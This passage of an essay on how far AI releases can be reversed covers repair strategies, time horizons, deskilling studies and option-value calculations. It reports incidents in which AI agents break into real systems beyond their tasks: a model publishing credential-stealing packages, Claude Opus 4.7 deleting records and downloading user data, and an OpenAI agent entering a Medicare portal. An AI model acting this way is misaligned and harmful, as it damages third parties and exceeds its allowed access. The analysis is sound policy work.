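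Deleting the package from PyPI stopped anyone else from installing it there, but did nothing for the 15 systems that had already run it. According to OSV (2026), a public database of security problems in open-source software, the package collected passwords and access keys as soon as someone installed it, sent them out, and then fetched and ran more code. In its entry on a different malicious package, OSV (2026) advises owners to treat any computer that ran it as fully compromised and to replace every password and key stored there. The entry also warns that removing the package may not remove everything that came with it.

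Bergen's strategies help classify the remaining damage. Some of the systems may have needed only remediation. For example, a scanner that wipes its isolated environment after every inspection removes the malicious code without anyone having to intervene.

The company with the stolen credentials could replace them, so the stolen copies would no longer work. It would also need to check whether the model had changed anything in the live database and repair any changes it found, which is reconstruction.

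Anthropic could not undo the model's access to the data. It could delete its own copies or lock them away, but the security company would have to trust that it had, much as the hospital's supplier has to trust the contractor. Whether anyone else could read the data at the collection point also matters, but Anthropic's July account did not address this.

That account gave few details of the repairs. On 27 July, Anthropic tried to notify the organisations affected by this incident and two similar ones. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, and Anthropic said it was working with them to put things right. It later said it had notified everyone affected.

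Anthropic reports that the model was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. Deleting the earlier package kept it from spreading, but it was the timeout that stopped the model from making more.

In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, deleted some records and downloaded user data in bulk. If the company had a recent backup, it could restore the deleted records within hours, but the backup would not remove the downloaded copies. For the victim of a break-in, copying can therefore be more drastic and permanent than deletion, though people tend to assume the opposite.

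Anthropic was lucky that security scanners installed the package, because they exist to run suspicious software and their owners know how to respond. If the 15 systems had belonged to dental practices, PyPI would have deleted the package just as quickly, but most of the damage would have remained, and the people affected would have known much less about how to repair it.

### Is compensation reversal at all?

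Suppose the security company's engineers spent a weekend replacing credentials and Anthropic paid for their time. It seems reasonable to say that Anthropic made up for the cost, but less natural to say that it reversed the incident.

The objection to counting compensation as reversal is that it changes something other than what went wrong. The patient is still dead however much the family receives. If payment counted as reversal, a rich enough company could reverse anything, and could work out the price before release. Bergen accepts that there may be good reasons to pay people, such as justice, but warns against calling a technology more reversible because its victims will receive compensation.

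A defender of compensation can reply that none of the four strategies truly undoes anything. Correcting a patient's chart, for example, doesn't undo a month of wrong doses. Compensation falls further short than the others, but it is the closest thing to reversal when nothing else is possible. Dismissing it might even give companies an excuse to do nothing about harms they call irreversible.

The reply is right that the company should pay, but the best available response to a loss doesn't always reverse it. A good artificial leg may be the best thing doctors can offer someone who has lost a leg, but it doesn't reverse the amputation.

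Losses of money, or of things that money can fully replace, are an exception, because compensating for them also restores what was lost. If the agent's provider pays the theatre the £50 that the lighting firm kept, the theatre has lost nothing from the cancellation.

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the person who was paid would still want back what they lost, if they could have it for free. The theatre wouldn't care which £50 it had. The woman who lost her job over the false accusation might no longer want the job, though she might well want the three years back. The dead patient's family would give up the money at once to have the patient back. A company that lists what it has done since withdrawing a model should therefore put payments like the family's under a separate heading, not among the effects it has undone.

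## How long effects last, and the time horizon for judging reversal

Whether a company has reversed a release depends partly on when somebody checks, so it has to date any list of the effects it has undone. The hospital may have corrected every chart by the end of the month, but a doctor who got used to the assistant's doses may still be prescribing too much a year later.

### Irreversible for ever, or for the next fifty years

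Environmental scientists face the same difficulty with glaciers and forests. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 papers that rely on the words "reversible" or "irreversible" and found two senses. In the categorical sense, no return to the earlier state is possible, as when a species dies out. In the relative sense, a return is possible but takes longer than a period people care about. Lost ice can build up again over geological time, so one scientist may call a glacier's disappearance reversible and another irreversible, even though they agree on the physical facts.

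Only about a quarter of the papers defined the terms. Just over half gave a time scale of decades, centuries or millennia, and nearly a fifth gave either no clear scale or a vague one such as "permanent". Similarly, if a developer calls a release "reversible" without giving a date, the public cannot tell by when it could be reversed.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines irreversibility relative to a time scale. According to the glossary in its *AR6 SYR Annex I*, a disturbed state is irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". In its previous assessment, which Buhr and colleagues quote alongside this definition, the IPCC compared recovery time with the time the system had taken to reach the disturbed state.

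The two definitions can classify the same effect differently. Suppose the hospital used the assistant for a month and its effect on the doctors takes a year to wear off. By the older definition, the effect is irreversible because recovery takes twelve times as long as the damage did. By the newer one, it is irreversible for someone who cares about the next month but reversible for someone who cares about the next decade.

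The older definition has one advantage, that nobody gets to choose the time scale. But it works badly for software, where damage is often very fast. An agent can scramble a file in a second, and if restoring the file took a minute, the damage would count as irreversible. The definition is also too lenient about slow harm. If a profession took 25 years to lose a skill and would need 25 years to regain it, the loss would count as reversible. The newer definition seems better for AI, as long as whoever uses it states the time scale.

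The IPCC counts only natural recovery, which suits climate scientists asking what the planet would do by itself. For an AI deployment, recovery should include repairs that people will actually carry out, because some effects, such as a wrong dose in a chart, last until a person corrects them. Repairs that are merely conceivable shouldn't count, since a change that is reversible in principle may not be reversible in practice, as one paper in the review points out.

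Removing the cause of an effect may not be enough to reverse it. Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on abrupt changes in the Earth's climate and ecosystems, gives the example of Greenland. Its ice could return, but only if the world became cooler than it was before industrialization, and regrowth would take far longer than the current losses. Similarly, a hospital that has let its pharmacists go doesn't get them back by switching off its AI assistant. It also has to take steps such as recruiting and training, which take years.

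### Which time scale matters for AI?

Buhr and colleagues report that two influential papers on climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Even a century is longer than most questions about a particular AI model require, and several shorter periods are more natural choices.

One time horizon for judging reversal is the time until an election, because its result depends on how much of the effect remains on polling day. Suppose a model persuades many voters of something false about a candidate, the provider withdraws the model, and the false belief fades within three months. If the vote is a year away, the belief will probably be gone by then. If the vote is two weeks away, the belief will still fade, but the government it helped elect may stay in office for years.

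Another time scale is the length of a career. Junior doctors who learned to set doses with the assistant may work for forty years. One who never learned to do it unaided could probably pick up the skill with a few months of practice, as long as there is someone to teach it. For a whole profession, the natural scale is a generation, because once the last people who could work without the software have retired, nobody is left to teach the rest. Repairing the loss may then take decades instead of months.

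Some effects need to be judged over even longer periods. A working recipe for a poison will be as useful to a murderer in fifty years as it is today. By Pols and Romijn's lifetime test, disclosing one is irreversible for nearly everyone alive.

No single period fits all of these effects. A sensible rule is to set the horizon for each one by when the affected people need back what they lost. The patient needs the right dose today, while the hospital needs doctors who can work unaided by the next time its computers fail. Having several horizons for one release makes a simple verdict harder, but a single horizon would be worse. A company that could choose it would be tempted to pick one long enough for short-lived effects to have faded and too short for slow ones to have appeared.

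Buhr and colleagues note that scientists may think in centuries while the people managing a lake or forest think in years and decades. Their review recommends stating whose interest a time scale reflects and opening the choice to democratic debate. A long time scale can also obscure losses. For example, calling the melting of glaciers reversible on geological time scales disregards the species that will die out in the meantime. Similarly, if a hospital regains lost skills after twenty years, the recovery does not help the patients it treated before then.

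### Noticing, withdrawing and fading

How long it takes to reverse a deployment depends on how quickly someone notices the problem, how quickly the provider withdraws the model, and how long the effects take to fade or be repaired. Anthropic took only hours to withdraw Fable 5, but noticing a problem can take far longer, as OpenAI and the Australian government found in 2026.

In June, OpenAI was training an experimental model that it didn't intend to release. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays the company's account that it had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published figures, but it found a way into non-public parts of the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands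 and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. Because the model was internal, this was not a deployment in the usual sense, but a released agent could do the same thing and also go unnoticed for some time.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the break-in to 18 June and the first notice to the government to 10 September, 84 days later. In Australian time, the gap was just under 83 days, because the break-in happened before dawn on 19 June in Canberra.

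Documents that the government later gave to parliament show the timeline. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), nobody at OpenAI recorded the incident for about 54 days. The company found it only because it reviewed billions of earlier runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had written up the Medicare incident by 12 August, but OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and used an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

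Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. He also said investigators would look into why the government's own systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

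People may also notice an incident before they know what happened. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but in its statement of 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency relying on the email might not have replaced the credentials.

The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", and the public evidence seems to support him. But the flaw was open for almost three months, and somebody with worse intentions could have used it during that time. Withdrawing the model would not have closed the flaw. The training task had presumably finished long before August, so by then there may have been nothing to switch off.

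OpenAI could reconstruct the incident only because it still had records of what its agents had done in June. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the review in August would have found nothing, and the problem might never have been noticed. A provider that wants to be able to reverse effects needs to keep its logs for at least as long as a problem might go unnoticed.

### Why the horizon decides the verdict

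A simple calculation shows how much the choice of date matters. Suppose the hospital's doctors have picked up the assistant's habit of prescribing too much blood thinner. The pharmacist notices on day 30, and withdrawal takes one day. After that the habit wears off, and the excess in the doses halves every 90 days. On any later day t, the share of the effect that remains is

(1/2)^((t − 31) / 90)

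By day 90, the assistant has been gone for 59 days and about 63% of the effect remains. By day 365, it has been gone for 334 days and about 8% remains. If the hospital counts the effect as reversed once 90% of it has disappeared, the company fails at 90 days and passes at a year.

Some effects, such as the leak of a diagnosis, don't fade after a model is withdrawn, and others can grow. For example, a programmer might use a model to write code with a security flaw, and other programmers might keep copying that code into new software, so that the number of affected programs doubles every 90 days after the model is gone.

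| Day | Habit that halves every 90 days | Leaked diagnosis | Flawed code that doubles every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 (withdrawal) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90 | 63% | 100% | 158% |
| 365 | 8% | 100% | 1,310% |

The doubling will eventually stop, and programmers may find the flaw and fix it. But while the growth lasts, the later the reversal is judged, the less complete it will look. An effect like this can also be too small to notice at 90 days, so a company may honestly report that it has found nothing left to repair.

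In this calculation, the habit falls to a tenth of its original size on about day 330. The first 30 days pass before anyone notices, withdrawal takes one day, and fading takes the other 299. A provider that practised until it could withdraw a model in an hour would reach that point less than a day sooner.

Noticing the problem sooner makes the effect end earlier and also makes it smaller. If the pharmacist had spotted the problem on day 15, everything would happen 15 days earlier, and the doctors would have had half as long to pick up the habit. If the habit builds up steadily while the assistant is in use, it would be only about half as strong at withdrawal. A percentage of the peak doesn't show this reduction, so anyone reporting that "8% remains" should also say how large the effect was at its peak.

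Judging reversal at a late date also leaves out the harm to patients while the habit was fading. A year after withdrawal, the company could truthfully say that the effect had almost gone. But the daily excess after withdrawal adds up to the equivalent of about 130 days at full strength (the 90-day half-life divided by the natural logarithm of 2), and the assistant was in use for only 31 days. Even if the habit had been at full strength from the first morning, about four-fifths of the total harm would have come after the company switched the assistant off.

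### What happens when doctors lose the AI

The 90-day half-life is invented, and few real ones have been measured. Some of the best evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI systems can analyze the video during the exam and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

A 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues raised the possibility of harm. It looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, and measured the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these examinations, and the share fell from 28.4% in the three months before each centre introduced the AI software to 22.4% in the three months after.

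The drop of six percentage points is large for a measure that matters to patients, but it is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the periods were short, so a change in the mix of patients or in the season could explain part of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network.

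The study doesn't quite test what happens when doctors lose their AI, though it is often read that way. The centres were still using the software for other patients. The doctors worked without it on some days, which may be harder on attention than giving it up altogether. The results therefore can't show whether detection recovers after withdrawal or how long recovery takes.

A Norwegian trial comes closer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. This time the measure was the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

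| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant difference between the first and last phases for either group. They therefore measured no loss of skill, and no lasting gain among the less experienced doctors. Withdrawing the software seems to have undone its benefit within months, so a complete reversal may remove a deployment's good effects as well as its bad ones.

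It is debatable how far this contradicts the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues express the before-and-after change as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change and lower figures mean fewer detections. For the experienced doctors it was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure, 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), falls just outside that range. The Norwegian trial therefore makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one look unlikely, but a smaller loss is still quite possible. The two teams also counted different kinds of growth.

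The trial has its own weaknesses. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. There was no group that never used AI, so the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed over the same months. The last-phase examinations came on average only about four months after the AI-assisted ones for the experienced doctors, and about six months after for the others. The trial measured the effects of short exposure over a short period, so it doesn't show what ten years of use would do.

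Both results could be right. Doctors who are used to AI may pay less attention on days without it, then recover once it is permanently withdrawn. That effect would be real but short-lived, and neither team tested for it. Nobody seems to have followed a group of doctors through years of use and then through withdrawal, which is the evidence a hospital with a long-established assistant would want.

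The effect on people still learning may also depend on how they used the AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI did better in their later examinations than those who learned without it. This is the opposite of deskilling, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one or two unusually talented trainees could account for the result.

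### Pupils and persuaded voters

In an experiment published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues gave students AI and took it away within the same lesson. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. They then sat an exam without help. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, but in the exam they scored 17% lower. Students who used the hint version mostly avoided this loss.

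Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study. But it provides little evidence of how long the effect lasts, because the students took the exam right after practicing. They had missed some learning, and they might have caught up by the following week or never. To judge whether switching off a school's chatbot would reverse its effects, someone would have to test the same students again at the end of the year.

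Studies that follow up with participants have found that the effects of persuasion last for varying lengths of time. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. Few people would want to undo this improvement, but it shows that the effect of one conversation can last two months without visibly fading.

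Political opinions may move back faster. In a much larger British experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40% of the shift in people's views remained after a month. If the shift fades at a constant percentage rate, its half-life is about 23 days and only about 6% would remain after three months. But the result is also consistent with 60% of the shift disappearing quickly and 40% being permanent, in which case about six times as much would remain after three months. A single follow-up can't distinguish between these possibilities.

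A researcher needs at least two follow-ups, preferably more, to learn the shape of an effect's decline. A provider that measures the effect once, sees that it has shrunk and extrapolates to zero may be wrong about how much of it will remain, which matters most.

### When to check

A short horizon makes the check much easier. After 90 days the provider probably still has its logs, most of the affected people are still at the same hospital, and a similar hospital that never used the assistant is still available for comparison, so someone can hold the provider to the result. But the check may come before slow harms have appeared. Detecting more small growths in colonoscopy is supposed to prevent deaths from cancer, but according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, no long-term studies yet show whether it does. A growth that a doctor misses this year may not become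 a cancer for many years.

Judging over a long horizon would reveal that harm, but by then it may be very hard to tell what caused it. In ten years a hospital might replace its dosing software three times, and many of the doctors who used the first version would have left. If errors had risen, the company that made the first version could blame the later versions, and it might be right. The hospital could also blame the company for mistakes its doctors would have made anyway.

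Small remaining effects are hard to detect even without such complications. The number of patients a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it aims to detect. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 5,000 colonoscopies to detect a change of five percentage points. An effect that had faded to 8% of that size would need more than 150 times as many, or over 750,000. A hospital that finds "no remaining effect" at one year therefore can't distinguish a small permanent loss from none. This may not matter for a rare and mild harm, but the same small loss at every hospital in a country could affect many patients.

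Long studies also take a long time to produce results. The Norwegian trial, which tested version 2 of its software, began in November 2021 and ended in June 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026. Language models change much faster than that. A particular model will be replaced long before anyone can measure what ten years with it did to its users, and the findings may not apply to its replacement.

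An effect that is hard to trace is still real, so these difficulties don't justify using only short horizons. It seems better to fix several dates before release and state what will be checked on each. For the hospital, the checks might cover the charts after a month, prescribing habits after 90 days and again after a year, and the doctors' ability to work unaided after five years. At 90 days the company could then report that the charts are correct, that the habits have partly worn off, and that it is too early to judge the doctors' skills. This is less satisfying than announcing that the release has been reversed, but it is harder to manipulate, because the company would have chosen the dates before it knew which ones would suit it.

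The hospital can get some warning of slow losses of skill by having doctors set doses without the assistant one day a month and having a pharmacist compare the results with the correct doses. If the doctors were getting worse, this would show it while there were still people who could teach them. The tests have to begin before the assistant arrives, because the hospital can't measure afterward how well the doctors managed without it.

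## Whether reversibility comes in degrees

Suppose the hospital's check at 90 days finds the charts corrected, the prescribing habit partly worn off and one patient dead. The company might call the release mostly reversed, treating reversibility as a matter of degree. The patient's family might reply that the release was irreversible, however much else was undone, because to them reversibility is all or nothing.

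### The case for yes or no

Some changes cannot be reversed, however much is spent. The review by Buhr and colleagues uses extinction as its example of this categorical irreversibility, and a patient's death or a leaked diagnosis belongs in the same group.

One study in their review looked at grassland taken over by juniper woodland and distinguished irreversible transitions from "hysteretic" ones. A hysteretic change can be reversed, but only if conditions move back well past the point at which it happened. A hospital that has let its pharmacists go is in that position. Replacing them is hard but possible, unlike bringing back a patient who has died.

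A yes-or-no notion of reversibility also suits decisions. A company either releases a model or doesn't, and a rule that an agent must never take an irreversible action on its own has to specify which actions are irreversible. If the rule instead required a reversibility score of 75 out of 100, a manager in a hurry could always argue that 71 was close enough.

But an effect that is irreversible now may become reversible later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, treats clearing a forest as irreversible to keep its model simple, but notes that in practice there are "many gradations of irreversibility". A forest that looks like the old one may grow back with a different ecology, and somebody may even recreate extinct species one day. Similarly, if an AI agent encrypts a company's archive and loses the key, nobody can restore the files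 today, but somebody might find a flaw in the encryption next year.

A strict notion is also too coarse to compare releases. If one irreversible effect were enough to make a release irreversible, nearly every release of a widely used model would count. A release that caused one death would get the same label as one that caused a thousand, and a company whose release had already caused one death could cause more without changing the label. Krakovna and colleagues rejected a measure of side effects for the same reason.

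### The case for degrees

Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be "a continuum, not a dichotomy", and that the useful question is how much reversal would cost. He accepts that restoration is sometimes literally impossible.

Reversals vary in how much effort they take, how complete they are, and who can make them. A pharmacist might correct forty charts in an afternoon, but 4,000 would take her every working afternoon for nearly five months, while patients went on taking the wrong dose. Her correction may also be incomplete, because some patients have moved away. Sometimes the person affected can't make the correction, as when the holder of a residence permit needs a ministry to reissue it.

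*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, defines reversibility as the extent to which we expect effects to fade once we stop sustaining them, or to be reversed if we actively try. Before a release, its reversibility is therefore an estimate, because nobody yet knows how much its effects will fade.

Reversibility can come in degrees even though "irreversible" has a strict meaning, just as glasses can be more or less full and some can be empty. Reversals can be cheap or expensive, quick or slow, but an effect is irreversible only if nobody can undo it at all. A deployment has many effects, and they will usually differ in how reversible they are. The company and the family can both be right if the company is talking about all the effects and the family about one of them.

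Bergen also concludes that reversibility is a matter of degree, for two reasons. First, commitments to a technology build up gradually, so stopping it becomes progressively harder. Second, his four ways of undoing outcomes range from close to the ideal to far from it.

He also found a technology that France had partly reversed. In the 1960s and 1970s the French utility EDF took control of building and running nuclear power stations from the atomic energy commission, and replaced the commission's gas-cooled reactors with pressurised water reactors. France dropped one reactor design and one way of organising the industry, but kept its nuclear programme.

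Bergen argues that the degree of reversibility also depends on the setting, because people differ in their ability to reverse a technology. The same assistant is more reversible in a hospital that kept its pharmacists than in one that didn't. Since the setting changes as people adapt to the technology, anyone who cares about reversibility has to keep reassessing it.

### The reversibility paradox

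Improving the ability to undo a technology's outcomes can weaken the ability to stop it, which Bergen calls the reversibility paradox. His example is partitioning and transmutation, which might greatly shorten the life of nuclear waste. It would make the outcomes of nuclear power easier to undo, but it needs large investments and complex infrastructure, so a country that adopted it might find it at least as hard to abandon as burying the waste.

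The same problem could arise at the hospital. Suppose the company wants to make the assistant's mistakes easier to fix, so it supplies a records system that logs every prescription the assistant handles and can correct them all at once. The system works only with the company's software, and after a few years it holds all the hospital's records. The hospital can then correct a week of bad prescriptions in an hour, but it can't easily stop using the company's software. Similarly, a coding model that wrote a million lines of faulty code may also be the quickest tool for repairing them, and the provider loses that tool if it switches the model off.

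Bergen says only that the two conditions can conflict, so the paradox is a risk that designers can try to avoid. For example, if the log were an ordinary file that any pharmacist could read, the hospital could repair its charts without depending on the supplier.

Bergen adds that a technology needs some stability to work at all, but becomes less reversible the more people build on it. If the hospital had to be ready to lose its assistant at any time, it would need to run a complete second system alongside it, and might reasonably decide that the assistant wasn't worth having. Bergen concludes that full reversibility is neither feasible nor desirable.

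People may even pay to give up flexibility. Sunstein calls the benefit they get precommitment value, and his example is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives its users a kind of guarantee that it can't take the model away. The people who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o might have valued that guarantee highly, although it would also have prevented OpenAI from withdrawing the model for a good reason.

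### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a precise reason to treat hard-to-reverse decisions differently. In their argument, as Sunstein recounts it, authorities must choose whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to loggers. The authorities don't yet know what the forest is worth, and logging would destroy it for good. Arrow and Fisher argued that in this situation it is worth paying something to wait for the missing information.

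In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk, because the average leaves out the chance to learn something and then choose differently.

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Someone who pays £20 extra for a refundable train ticket is buying an option, which is worth having only if she might change her mind. The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the amount by which waiting beats the better of the two commitments available today. Waiting has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, at least one choice is hard to reverse, and people can learn something in the meantime.

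In the OECD's worked example, a government chooses between keeping a forest and farming the land. If the forest turns out to be valuable, keeping it yields 320 and farming the land later yields 140. If it turns out not to be, keeping it yields only 60, so farming is better. A government that waits to learn the forest's value can pick the better option, but it loses that choice if it fells the trees first.

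### A release over two periods

A similar calculation shows what partial reversibility is worth to an AI company. Suppose there are two periods, and the company can release a model now or wait one period. A sound model brings a benefit of 10 in each period of use, and a harmful one brings a loss of 30. The company thinks the model has an 80% chance of being sound, and it will find out whether it is at the end of the first period.

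If it releases now, the expected result for the first period is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. If the model proves sound, the company keeps it running, which adds 0.8 × 10, or 8, for the second period. If the model proves harmful, the company withdraws it and starts repairs. Withdrawal prevents a share r of the harm the model would have done in the second period, so the expected loss there is 6 − 6r. Repair undoes a share u of the harm from the first period, which gives back 6u. The total is

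2 + 8 − (6 − 6r) + 6u = 4 + 6r + 6u

If the company waits and the truth emerges anyway, it releases the model only if the model is sound, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8.

If a release cannot be reversed at all, releasing the model immediately is worth 4. Never releasing it is worth 0, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits would favour release. But waiting is worth 8, so its quasi-option value is 4.

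| Release | r | u | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing reversible | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Published weights, no repair | 0.3 | 0 | 5.8 | 8 |
| Published weights, some repair | 0.3 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 8 |
| Hosted, no repair | 0.95 | 0 | 9.7 | 8 |
| Hosted, some repair | 0.95 | 0.4 | 12.1 | 8 |

The shares are invented, but in this example the value of an early release rises steadily with reversibility, while the decision changes only once, from waiting to releasing. Without repair, release beats waiting when r is above two thirds, so a company that could prevent 60% of the later harm should wait, and one that could prevent 70% should release.

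The two-thirds line depends heavily on the other numbers, particularly the company's confidence that the model is sound. If that were 75% instead of 80%, release would only be as good as waiting, even with perfect withdrawal. At about 86%, release would be as good as waiting even if the company could withdraw nothing. Few developers can tell a 75% chance from an 86% one before release, so getting this estimate right may matter more than fine judgements about reversibility. The OECD describes a similar result from a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, where quasi-option value justified saving more forest but mattered considerably less than valuing the forest's ordinary benefits properly.

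The case for waiting also assumes that the truth can be learned without a release. If further testing has only a one-in-three chance of revealing it, waiting is worth 4, no more than immediately releasing a model that nobody can withdraw. Some faults appear only in use, as O'Brien warned, which is an argument for releasing early. The argument is uncomfortable because it relies on the model's users to discover those faults.

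A small trial can often provide the same information at less risk. Suppose the company gives the model to a tenth of its users in the first period, the benefits and harms shrink in proportion, and the trial still reveals the truth. Even with no withdrawal and no repair, this is worth 0.2 + 8 − 0.6, or 7.6, nearly as much as waiting when the truth emerges on its own. The trial only works if access stays limited to that tenth. A company that publishes the weights can't run such a trial, because anyone who has them can pass them on.

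Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied simpler choices than this, in which the decision is all or nothing or the benefits rise in a straight line. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that their result holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. But it can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another. The prospect of learning is therefore usually, but not always, a reason to keep options open.

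Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein points out that this is common in environmental policy, where money spent on preventing one kind of damage cannot be recovered and the prevention may cause other damage. If waiting delays the model's discovery of the kidney drug by a year, the deaths of children who needed it that year are as irreversible as any poisoning. The calculation counts the benefits lost by waiting, but only as numbers on the same scale as the harms.

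### When reversing has a price

The example treats withdrawal as free, which it rarely is. Abel and Eberly (1996), in *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility*, study the equivalent problem for a firm that can buy equipment at one price and sell it only at a lower one. A bakery might pay £10,000 for an oven that it could resell for £8,000. The purchase would be reversible at no cost if the two prices were equal and irreversible if the oven had no resale value, but most real purchases lie in between.

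Their solution gives the firm two limits instead of one. It should buy more equipment when the return on the last piece rises above the upper limit, sell when the return falls below the lower limit, and otherwise do nothing. The bakery may therefore sensibly keep an oven it would not buy today. Similarly, a provider may keep running a model it would not release today, because withdrawing it would cost more than tolerating it.

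The calculations in *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* suggest that even when equipment resells for only slightly less than its purchase price, a firm's costs of holding it are closer to those of a firm that can never sell than to those of a firm that can sell without loss. "Nearly reversible" can therefore be a misleading description. The calculations come from a model of business investment, though, so they are only suggestive about AI.

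The two-period example shows the same thing. The hosted model without repair was worth 9.7, well above the value of waiting. Suppose that shutting it down costs 10, as much as a sound model earns in one period. The company would pay this only if the model proved harmful, so the expected cost is 2 and the value of the release falls to 7.7. Waiting is then better again, even though the company can still prevent 95% of the later harm.

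Baley and Blanco (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility*, use detailed investment data to estimate the gap between what firms pay for capital such as machinery and what they can resell it for. Released models have no resale market, so a provider would have to look at its contracts and what its customers would lose to work out the cost of withdrawing a model.

Reversal can also become harder because of what people have already put in. Sunstein discusses a 1989 case in which Judge Stephen Breyer considered an American law that requires officials to study environmental effects before they act. Breyer thought officials who commit themselves without the study are less likely to change course afterwards, partly because of an instinct against tearing down what they have built. A company's staff may feel the same about a model they have spent two years on, which would lower r without any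 change in the software.

### Six stages of burying waste

Nuclear waste engineers have a usable graded scale of retrievability. In 2007 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency began a four-year project on reversing decisions about waste and retrieving the waste itself. Its scale covers a waste package from surface storage into the distant future.

| Stage | Where the waste is | What it takes to get it back |
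|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a store | Lift the packages out with the usual equipment |
| 2 | In an open disposal cell underground | Reverse the steps that put them there |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Break the seal first |
| 4 | In a sealed zone of the repository | Dig out the filled tunnels, then break the seals |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Sink a new shaft or tunnel from the surface |
| 6 | In the ground in the distant future, with the packages decayed | Mine the waste itself |

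Retrieving radioactive waste becomes slower, more expensive and more dependent on specialists at each stage, but no stage makes it strictly impossible. The number of stages is a matter of convenience. Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management defined three levels of retrieval, the first of which is reversing the process that put the waste in place.

A higher number isn't necessarily worse. A store is easy to empty, but people must guard and maintain it for as long as it holds waste. A closed repository is meant to stay safe without anyone there. Operators therefore deliberately give up retrievability for protection that needs less attention.

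The scale works as a single ranking because each stage keeps the obstacles of the previous ones and adds another. For example, the cells stay sealed when the tunnels are filled, so stage 4 is at least as hard to reverse as stage 3, whether difficulty is measured in money, time or equipment.

It also covers only the task of getting the packages back. It doesn't measure how much of the damage from a leak someone could repair. An equivalent scale for AI could rank how hard it is to recover a model's copies, but would leave out the effects of the model's use.

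### Deployments that no one can rank

Deployments are harder to rank on a single scale of reversibility once their effects are included. Suppose a company hosts an AI tutor for 20 million pupils, and for two years it has taught them a faulty way of working out percentages. The company can switch it off within an hour, but millions of people will go on making the mistake. Now suppose 40 strangers have downloaded a small open-weight model that identifies mosses from photographs. Nobody can make them delete it, but it has only mislabelled a few specimens.

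The tutor is easier to withdraw and the moss model has left fewer effects. Two more deployments show what can still be ranked.

| Deployment | Can the developer end all use? | Effects left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted moss model, 40 users | Yes | Few |
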